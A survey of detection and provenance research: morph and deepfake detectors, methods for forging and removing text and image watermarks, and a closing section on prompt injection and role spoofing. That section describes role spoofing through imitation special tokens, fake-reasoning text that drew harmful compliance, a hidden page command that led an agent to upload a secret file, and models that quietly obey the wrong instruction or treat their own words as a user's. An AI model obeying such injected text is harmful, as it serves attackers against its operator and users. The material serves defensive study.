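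### Morphs, photographs and masks: NIST's evaluations

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST computer scientist Mei Ngan presented results for face recognition systems from five leading developers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the systems had become much less likely over seven years to miss a genuine match, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. The geometry above would lead us to expect this. Ngan suggested that morphing might stop being a problem if systems could tell twins apart, since a system that precise should also detect that a morph doesn't quite match either person.

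Until then, a separate detector has to find the morphs. Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images* describes cases where officials have only the suspicious photograph, and the software must look for traces of blending in it. In other cases they also have a trusted picture, such as one taken at the border, and the software can compare the two. One of the leading two-image detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 genuine photograph in 100. Single-image detectors still have trouble with new kinds of morph, and NIST has recently added two kinds made with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

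Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, conclude that some detectors are now accurate enough for practical use. They also suggest a more direct remedy, which is to have a trusted office take the picture. This would considerably reduce the threat, which depends on applicants supplying their own photographs. For photographs already in circulation, NIST's *FATE MORPH* has a new test of "demorphing", which tries to recover the original faces from a blend.

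In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) of NIST evaluated 82 passive liveness-check algorithms that use only ordinary two-dimensional images. The report, as quoted in a vendor's announcement on GuruFocus, describes about 20,000 attack attempts of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them also on detecting people hiding their own identity. It kept some attack types secret so that developers couldn't tune their software to them.

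Performance depended heavily on the type of attack. ID R&D's algorithm had an APCER near zero for printed photographs and screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Only three algorithms kept the BPCER below 5% on them, which Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* treats as the limit for practical use. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved detection. The test covered objects presented to a camera, so its results do not carry over to injected video.

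### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar material

Tests of deepfake detectors better show how well software recognises synthetic faces once they are in the system. The tests use collections of pictures and videos instead of live logins, so they measure the detector rather than the whole identity check.

In *DF26*, the newest of these tests, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public settings and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 matching fakes. They excluded clips with captions or logos, gave all clips the same length and resolution, and removed the sound, so that detectors could not rely on such differences. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on CelebDF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps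 and animated faces, but fell to between 0.440 and 0.697 on the new clips.

The averages hide large differences between generators. One detector scored 0.929 on text-generated clips from Wan 2.2 but only 0.567 on text-generated clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Another scored 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip.

Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector to see whether its old training data was to blame. Each new version learned from clips of official statements by one generator, and they tested it on the other two kinds of scene:

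| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average over all generators and modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.723 |

Training the detector on HunyuanVideo output greatly improved its performance on three commercial generators it had never seen. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data. But the training didn't help with Kling, and training on LTX output lowered the detector's average performance, so a developer can't tell in advance which examples will help a detector with the next generator.

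Material from social media causes similar losses. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* is a collection of deepfakes shared online in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, which leaves a detector that started near 1 no better than guessing, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that commercial products were markedly less accurate on this collection than their vendors advertised. Losses were smaller on WildDeepfake, an older collection of online deepfakes. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector's AUC fell from about 0.99 on laboratory collections to about 0.80 on WildDeepfake.

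Some of the reported loss reflects poor tuning. In earlier tests on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, three open-source models scored 61% to 69% accuracy, even after further training, and the best commercial detector scored 82%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% with one of the simple open approaches by choosing its training settings more carefully. That closes most of the gap between open and commercial detectors, but a system that misclassifies about one item in five is still a weak basis for granting account access.

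In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images with modern methods to test detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and JPEG compression and image enhancement could significantly reduce the detectors' performance further.

### A day of logins

Even a check that performs as well in use as it did in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10,000 logins a day, 10 of which are attacks, and its spoof check misses 5% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users. On an average day:

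- 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 attackers get past the check, or one every two days.
- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 attackers set off an alarm.
- 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200 genuine users set off an alarm as well.

Only 4.5% of the alarms are real (9.5 of about 209). Genuine users outnumber attackers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the attacks do. For half the alarms to be real, the check would have to reject fewer than 1 genuine user in 1,000 and still catch 95% of attacks.

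An alarm is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and locking the account each time would mostly shut out genuine users. Asking for a second proof of identity that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a security key, makes more sense. The same arithmetic applies to morphs. If 10 of every 10,000 passport photographs were morphs, a detector that catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would raise about 107 alarms, only about 7 of them for actual morphs. Ngan suggested running such detectors behind the scenes and having staff investigate the flagged photographs afterwards.

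The operator also can't learn much from the number of alarms about whether the check still works. Suppose attackers switch to a new generator and the check begins to miss half of them. Five attackers a day now get past it, ten times as many as before, but the number of daily alarms falls only from about 209 to 205. That change is smaller than the normal day-to-day variation, so the operator is unlikely to notice it.

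## Watermarks, signed metadata and text detectors under forgery

Deepfake detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so a new generator can defeat them. The alternative is to mark content deliberately when it is made. A generator can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its output, or a camera or program can attach a signed record of where the content came from. Without either, a detector can only judge by style.

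### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random, favouring high scores. The best-known text watermark, introduced by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, adjusts these scores. A secret key and the preceding text determine a "green list", a random-looking part of the vocabulary that changes from step to step. The model adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ.

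Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and δ is 2. At a step where the model would normally have a 25% chance of choosing a green token, the bonus raises that chance to 71%. Where the next word is almost certain, as in the second half of a famous name, the bonus changes little. This keeps the text readable but weakens the mark in predictable passages.

The detector needs the key and the text. It reconstructs the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes

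z = (G − γT) / √(γT(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus over what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. For T = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance alone gives 50 green tokens with a standard deviation of 6.1. A threshold of z = 4 therefore requires at least 75. By the usual normal approximation, an unmarked text has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching z = 4.

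Any text with 75 green tokens passes the watermark test, whoever wrote it. A forger can produce green tokens by learning from the model's output roughly which tokens it favours, whereas producing a valid digital signature requires the private key.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark to make machine output look unmarked, or forge one to make other content look like the output of a particular model. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, using "robustness" for a mark's ability to survive changes and "security" for its resistance to forgery and misuse. Forgery can damage a company by attributing hateful or illegal content to its model, or discredit a real photograph by making it look AI-generated.

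Text watermarks are often easy to remove. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite passages carrying an open-source version of SynthID, Google's watermark. The detector had found the watermark in 192 passages, and rewriting removed it from 178 of them. An automatic grader rated 170 of those 178 rewrites as good enough. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

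Making a watermark more robust can make one kind of forgery easier. For example, a genuine 200-token response with 142 green tokens has a z-score of 15. An attacker could reverse its meaning by changing ten tokens, perhaps inserting a "not" or replacing a name. If each green list depends only on the preceding token, these edits affect the colour of at most 20 tokens, so at least 122 are still green and the z-score is still about 12. The detector correctly finds the model's watermark, but the model never wrote the altered message, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the key.

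### Forging text watermarks

To mark a new text, an attacker has to learn the watermark's pattern. If a word follows another much more often in marked text than in ordinary text, it is probably on the green list in that context. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev built tables of such counts from a model's responses. They reported average success rates above 80% for both forgery and removal, at a cost of under $50.

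Li and colleagues tested this attack and a later one, DE-MARK, on four versions of the green-list watermark, with 100 forged texts for each combination. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of DE-MARK's forgeries and none of the unmarked texts. When forgeries also had to score at least 3 from an automatic quality grader, DE-MARK's success rate fell to between 47% and 64%. The detector accepted at most 1% of the older attack's forgeries. DE-MARK had much better access, since it could send the model chosen prompts and see token probabilities, while the older attack used only collected text.

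The older attack can still be effective in other conditions. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) used it against four green-list watermarks with a bonus (δ) of 4, and it succeeded in 64% to 87% of attempts. Li and colleagues had used a bonus of 2. A larger bonus leaves a clearer pattern to learn, which may explain the difference in success rates, although the two studies also used different models.

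Aremu and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful, of a kind the provider's model would refuse to write. In one experiment, attackers with 100 or fewer watermarked samples succeeded at most 9% of the time. With 10,000 samples, success rose to 79% for an attacker using the same model as the provider and 63% for one using a weaker model. Without the requirement that the text be harmful, success reached 100%.

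### Forging image watermarks

Many image watermarks hide a string of bits in small changes to the pixels. A decoder reads the bits, and the detector accepts the image if enough of them match the provider's message. With a 40-bit message, requiring 26 matches keeps false positives below 5%.

In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) forged image watermarks without knowing how they worked. They trained an image generator on 5,000 marked images, and because every image carried the mark, the generator learned to reproduce it. They then added a little noise to an unmarked picture and had the generator remove the noise, which added the mark and left the picture looking almost the same. Across four openly available watermarks, the detector accepted 97% of the forgeries on average, at a threshold that 5% of unmarked images pass.

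They also attacked the watermark in Amazon's Titan image generator, a commercial system with a public detector. The detector accepted 399 of 400 forged images, mostly with its highest confidence rating. An earlier method, which estimates the mark by averaging many images, had succeeded 28% to 42% of the time. After the researchers reported the problem, Amazon released an update on March 28, 2025, which it said made detection more robust. In its statement, Amazon didn't say how many forgeries the updated detector accepts.

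An attacker can sometimes forge a watermark from one marked image instead of thousands. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to prefer ordinary photographs to copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added. They then adjusted a marked image until the network rated it as more natural. Subtracting the cleaned image from the marked one gives an estimate of the watermark, which an attacker can add to another picture. The table shows the percentage of hidden bits that survived this transfer, compared with averaging 100 marked images, where guessing would give 50%.

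| Watermark | Correct bits, from one marked image | Correct bits, from averaging 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |

These percentages are shares of bits, so they don't directly show how many forgeries a detector would accept. Still, 83% of MBRS's 256 bits is about 212, compared with 128 from guessing.

CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so averaging isolates it. Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture, so averaging doesn't work, but its decoder largely ignores the picture and accepts a pattern made for a different one. With TrustMark, both the pattern and the decoder's reading of it depend on the picture, which may be why it was the hardest to forge. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject patterns taken from other images. They also point out that some systems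 use watermarks to authenticate press photographs, where a forged mark would make a fake look real.

Diffusion models generate a picture step by step from random noise. "Semantic" watermarks such as Tree-Ring put a pattern in that starting noise instead of altering the finished pixels. Dong and colleagues' attack failed against Tree-Ring, whose detector accepted only 3% to 6% of the forgeries, about the rate for unmarked images. They suggested semantic watermarks as a defence, but in *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025), Zhu, Li and colleagues forged them by estimating the starting noise of one marked image with a publicly available model, then using that noise to regenerate another picture. Detectors for Gaussian Shading, another semantic watermark, accepted 99% to 100% of the forgeries made from Stable Diffusion XL images.

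### Several keys instead of one

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that works with existing watermarks. The provider keeps several keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tries all of them and accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who learns from a mixture of responses tends to reproduce parts of several watermark patterns, so a strong imitation is likely to match more than one key.

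The table shows success rates for harmful forgeries on two sets of test prompts, first with one key and then with four. In the averaging attack, the attacker learns token statistics from watermarked text, as Jovanović and colleagues did. In the distillation attack, the attacker trains a model on that text.

| Attack and test set | One key | Four keys, any match accepted | Four keys, exactly one match required |
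|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, AdvBench | 75% | 51% | 21% |
| Averaging, RealHarmfulQ | 73% | 45% | 18% |
| Distillation, AdvBench | 82% | 54% | 6% |
| Distillation, RealHarmfulQ | 74% | 48% | 1% |

Most of the benefit in the distillation tests comes from rejecting texts that match several keys. Dong and colleagues tried an image variant in which the detector accepted any of 100 messages. Their attack still succeeded 73% to 78% of the time with 5,000 marked images, and at least 93% of the time with 20,000, which they estimate would cost about $800 to generate.

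Aremu and colleagues also derive a limit on forgery. Suppose a forged text sets off each of r keys with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it sets off exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1)

which is largest when p = 1/r. For four keys the maximum is 0.75³, or 42%, however many samples the attacker has collected. More keys lower this ceiling only slowly, and it never falls below about 37%. The much lower rates in the table reflect how these particular attacks performed, so a better attack could do worse damage and still stay within the limit.

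The limit also assumes that the attacker can't tell which responses share a key. Forgery success reached 65% when the attacker had samples labelled by key. When attackers had to sort the samples themselves, it reached 62% against one watermark and 45% against another.

In these tests, the detector missed only 3% of genuine texts with four keys and none with one. Each extra key gives an unmarked text another chance to match by accident, so the provider has to use a stricter threshold for each key, which makes the mark easier to remove. A document that combines several genuine responses may match two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend treating multiple matches as a reason for review, not as proof of forgery.

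### Tying the mark to the content

Multiple matches at least alert the provider to a possible attack. An ordinary rejected forgery looks like unmarked content, so the provider learns nothing from it. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tripwire-WM, an image watermark meant to expose forgeries as well as reject them.

The starting noise of a diffusion model is a long list of numbers, each with a sign and a size. Earlier watermarks hid their pattern in the signs. Tripwire-WM keeps that pattern and stores a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows in the sizes. To check an image, the verifier runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, reads the stored summary and compares it with a fresh summary of the image. If a forger reuses the noise from a marked cat picture to make a picture of something else, the stored summary still describes the cat, and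 the mismatch shows that someone has moved the mark.

Wang and colleagues tested the watermark defence Tripwire-WM against a forger who had the provider's own image generator. It accepted none of the forgeries that put a stolen mark on an existing picture, and at most 1.8% of those that generated a new picture from stolen noise. An earlier defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55.0% of the first kind and 46.2% of the second. Tripwire-WM accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images, at a threshold meant to accept only one unmarked image in a million.

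The system needs a summary of the picture before the final version exists, so it first generates a draft, which roughly doubles the time per image. Heavy processing can make the stored summary unreadable, in which case the verifier returns "unverified". The summary is deliberately coarse because it has to match for different pictures generated from the same prompt, so a forger who keeps the general subject but changes an important detail might go undetected. The network that computes the summaries has to stay secret, and unlike the cryptographic key, it has no mathematical guarantee. Only the provider or a service it trusts can check images, so newspapers and readers would have to rely on their answer.

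### Signed metadata: Content Credentials

Anyone can check a digital signature. The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. Cao and colleagues list OpenAI and Meta among the companies that use or support the standard.

A Content Credential contains statements about a file, such as which device or program made it, when, and how it was later edited. It also contains a hash of the file's contents, a short number that changes with practically any change to those contents. The camera or program uses its private key to sign the statements and the hash, and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. Editing software that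 supports Content Credentials can add a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file's history stays with the file.

If every check passes, the holder of that key signed these statements about this exact file. An outsider can't transfer the signature to another picture the way Souček and colleagues transferred watermarks.

Signed metadata is much easier to remove than to forge. Screenshots don't copy it, and many websites discard it when users upload files. According to Dong and colleagues, OpenAI has said invisible watermarks are better than metadata because they survive screenshots, compression and cropping. The two methods therefore have opposite weaknesses, and a provider can use both. A missing credential is only weak evidence that a photograph is fake as long as most genuine photographs don't have one.

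A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real. A camera signs whatever its sensor records, even if the scene was staged with actors or is a high-quality print of a generated image. The signature gives a very high likelihood ratio for the claim that a particular key signed the file, but its strength as evidence that the event happened is limited by the signer's honesty and the camera's ability to control what it signs.

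Signed metadata failed in Nikon's Z6III, a camera that gained C2PA signing in 2025. A user found that its multiple-exposure mode, which combines a stored picture with a new one, could produce a signed file from a picture taken on a camera without C2PA support. The signatures were valid, and nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen a key, but the camera had signed a picture it hadn't taken. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service that issued the certificates and revoked those it had already issued. Because a signature on such a file looks the same as one on a genuine photograph, the revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong.

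### Detectors that judge by style

Most text has no watermark or signature, so schools, publishers and websites use detectors that look for a machine's writing style. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, on the theory that machines choose likely words more often than people do. Both kinds rely on cues that people and machines can change without a secret key.

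In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on all such detectors:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for X-ray models and deepfake detectors. Here it is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and machines produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

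The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Applying this limit at every threshold and computing the area under the resulting curve gives the formula. For TV = 0.2 it is

0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68

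so even a perfect detector would rank a machine text above a human one only 68% of the time.

The ceiling depends on the value of TV, which the formula doesn't supply. At a TV of 0.5 the ceiling is 0.875, and at 0.9 it is 0.995, which would hardly restrict a detector. Measuring TV for real writing is very difficult because the number of possible texts is so large. TV also depends on which people and which model are compared. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people. That is plausible, but developers also train models to answer in a recognisable style that few people share.

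The limit also applies to one text at a time. Suppose TV is 0.2 for single passages, but a detector has 200 independent passages that all come from the same source. It can count how many fall in the set of texts that best separates human from machine writing, and keep its false positive and false negative rates both below 2%. This could help a website assess an account with a long history, but not a teacher with a single essay. A watermark avoids the problem by making the machine's word choices more distinctive to anyone with the key.

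Recent tests suggest that TV is still high for unaltered machine text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of different genres and lengths, and the commercial detectors did better. The best of them, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. By Sadasivan and colleagues' inequality, a detector can catch 95% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 0.5% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.945 for those texts. The figure of 0.2 therefore illustrates the formula and should not be read as an estimate for current models.

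These results don't show how a detector would perform on other writers or against every method of disguise. Earlier detectors did badly with both. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary made their writing more predictable. In the same year, Krishna and colleagues ran machine-written text through a paraphrasing program, which cut the share that one detector, DetectGPT, caught from 70.3% to 4.6% at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human text. Newer detectors have clearly improved, since Pangram held up against the rewriting tools that Jabarian and Imas tried, but people who want to avoid detection can keep trying tools until one works.

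The two kinds of error also affect different people. Missing a machine-written text benefits someone who set out to deceive, while a false accusation harms an honest writer, who usually can't prove how they wrote the text. Drafts and a document's editing history can help because they are better evidence of how someone produced the text than its style is.

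## How language models work out who is speaking

A language model also relies on style to infer who wrote each part of its input. An agent reads its owner's request, the web pages it has fetched and its own earlier replies, and it should follow instructions from only some of these. The operator's software assembles the input, so it always has access to the source of each passage, but the model has to infer the source from the text it receives.

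### One stream, divided into roles

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows separate messages. The sequence contains the operator's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, and the output of tools, such as web pages and emails. A set of formatting rules called a chat template joins these and labels each with its role.

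The labels rely on special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary. Each message consists of an opening special token, the name of the role, the content, and a closing special token. An outsider can type the characters that stand for a special token, but the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can break them up into ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that in Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the same twelve characters can become one special token or six ordinary ones. The two versions look identical in a log. If the tokenizer always breaks up these characters in outside text, only the operator's software can produce a special token, so the token works like a credential.

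Roles matter because they carry different amounts of authority. Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, and developers now train models to follow one. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, ranks system messages highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool output. If the system message forbids sharing customer records and a user asks for them, the model should refuse. It should treat the text of a web page as information rather than as instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following a hierarchy from ordinary instruction following, which covers whether a model does what a given instruction requires but not which of two conflicting instructions should win.

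Some attackers use prompt injections to try to make the model disregard the hierarchy, for example by inventing an emergency. Others use role spoofing, which makes tool output look like a message from the user. Even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will then carry out the attacker's instruction, because it misidentifies the sender.

### A correct rule that training need not find

A simple rule gives the right sender every time. The model looks back to the most recent special token that opens a message and reads the role name after it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to do this. In their construction, the first layer records whether a message opening comes just before each role name. The second layer gives every earlier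 position a score:

κ × position + β × (role name + after a real opening + η × after an imitation opening)

Each bracketed item is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The model reads the role from the position with the highest score. The κ term raises the score of more recent positions, and β is large enough to outweigh any difference in position. The value of η sets how much weight an imitation made of ordinary tokens gets.

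Suppose κ is 1 and β is 2,000. A web page arrives with a genuine "tool" label at position 100, which scores 100 + 2 × 2,000 = 4,100. At position 300, the page contains an imitation opening followed by the word "user". If η is 0, that word scores 300 + 2,000 = 2,300, and the model correctly identifies the speaker as "tool". If η is 1, it scores 300 + 2 × 2,000 = 4,300, and the model identifies the speaker as "user".

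Ordinary conversations contain no imitation openings, so η is always multiplied by zero and both versions produce exactly the same output. Any number of such conversations would leave the choice between them open. The model could also ignore the labels and judge by content, for instance by treating short requests as user messages and structured data as tool output. The three rules differ only under attack:

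| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitation opening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Trust any opening, real or imitation | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real openings | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The horse classifier was in the same position, since the tag predicted the label about as well as the animal did in its training pictures. The proof shows that a network could compute the correct rule, but it doesn't show that real models use any of these three exactly.

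### Task and position as shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, studied which rules a model learns in practice. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small model, Llama 3 8B, on about 2,300 examples. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a request of its own. For example, the task might be to classify a question as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text might ask what would happen if people lived forever. The correct response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The examples contained no attacks, so the model couldn't do well in later tests by memorising what attacks look like.

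Training raised the model's success rate against one set of attacks from 10% to 90%. But its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, because it had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of which role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this, and the model's success rate against a harder set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

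The corrected model relied on another shortcut. It treated text near the start of the conversation as privileged and gave everything later about equal weight. This had worked in training because the main instruction always came first. When the researchers put a few harmless sentences before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Sentences placed after the instruction generally did less harm. To check that the cause was the instruction's distance from the start and not the added wording, the researchers inserted blank tokens instead, and in another test changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Both changes had the same effect.

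Training against attacks can make a model less sensitive to roles. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on instruction-hierarchy data, then tested the original and fine-tuned models on prompts containing a sentence that told the model to ignore its restrictions. The original model refused 100% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it was in the system message, which has the authority to lift restrictions. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. It appears to have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained such a sentence, regardless of who wrote it.

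Wang and colleagues suspect that special tokens are too weak a signal, because they appear only at the edges of a message and text in this format is rare in initial training data. They therefore marked every token by leaving a gap of several hundred between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user message. Without any swapped examples, this raised the rate at which Llama resisted attempts to extract the system message from 33% to 62%, but the rate at which it resisted attempts to take over the task rose only from 33% to 37%. Extra training for the boundary tokens made almost no difference. The experiments covered two small models and only the system and user roles.

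*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes another method, which adds a learned vector for the role to every token. The paper also cites earlier evidence that simply stating the hierarchy in the prompt helps little.

### Measuring the inferred role

Outputs alone can't show whether a model mistook the sender or recognised the sender and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, therefore looked inside the model with role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the vector the model computes for each token. They took passages of ordinary web text, put the same passages under each of five role labels, and trained the probe to tell which label a token was under. Since the wording was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. Its output for the user role is

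userness of token t = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the token's vector, usually from a middle layer of the network. The probe gives corresponding scores for the other roles.

The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models. When they moved users' messages under the tool label, userness should have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. When they removed every label from a conversation in another test, the model's reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning, compared with 85% when correctly labelled. Wording and labels therefore shift the model's internal state in the same direction, with wording having the larger effect.

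For the system role, position mattered more. The score fell steadily through a text, and inserting system labels later had no effect. This fits the shortcut Wang and colleagues found.

To connect the scores with behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and hid in it a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest band of userness and 70% in the highest. Only 24% of the variants claimed that the command came from the user, but they made up the entire top 5% by userness. An identity claim thus had much the same internal effect as a genuine label. Outside text written in the style of a model's own reasoning could also pass for that reasoning and make several models from late 2025 comply with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues say in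 a later write-up that leading closed models now mostly resist this.

Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. The write-up describes cases where Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote something in its own reply that sounded like a user's instruction and later treated it as one. An agent that does this could approve its own actions.

### Prediction, cause and obedience

The probe's score predicts whether an attack will succeed, but that doesn't prove that role confusion causes the success. Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, repeated the reasoning experiments on one of the four models with 16 harmful requests, and reported results in the same direction in a post on the forum LessWrong. He then tried to change the inferred role without changing the text, by pushing the model's internal state along the direction the probe reads. This changed the probe's score but not the model's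 behaviour. However, pushing along a direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had hardly any effect, so the test couldn't show whether role confusion causes attacks to succeed.

Mogford also replaced the internal representation of successful attack passages with that of plainly worded versions. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. About 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the dimensions the probe reads, and the probe no longer predicted success among passages in the same style. These results also suggest that the inferred role may be only a side effect.

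One of the paper's authors replied that the agent experiment gives better evidence of cause, because the command stayed fixed while the surrounding text changed both its userness and its success. The author argued that any other explanation would have to involve something very close to role identity. This argument assumes that the surrounding text affects success only through the role the model infers. That text might also make the command more noticeable in a long web page, so the experiment supports the causal claim but doesn't prove it. The difference between cause and correlation matters more for repairing models than for detecting attacks, because a reliable correlation is enough for detection.

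A model can also register a conflict between two sources and still follow the wrong one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on contradictory system and user instructions. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, although a probe could read a signal about the conflict from its internal state. Recognizing roles better would therefore not be enough to make such a model put system instructions first. However, a signal that a probe can read may reflect formatting and play no part in the model's decision.

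Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated cues that usually occur together. They sent identical instructions to 14 open models and varied only where the instructions appeared, which role carried them and whether a written label named the source. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that chose a side. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model usually followed the later one.

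When instructions conflicted on tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often if it was in the real system message than if it was in a user message with a label naming the operator. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The models mentioned the conflict in at most 3% of replies, so a user would rarely learn of it.

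A change of language can help a model tell where one instruction ends and another begins. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain across all 13 was 3 points.

### Imitating the boundary itself

Special tokens protect a model only if outsiders can't insert them. Zhan and colleagues found that common server software turns a marker typed into a tool result into the real special token. They tested four families of open models on InjecAgent, a benchmark that records whether an agent uses the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. They kept the text the same and changed only whether the tokenizer split the markers. Splitting creates extra tokens, so they added the same number to the comparison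 version. In three families, splitting lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points.

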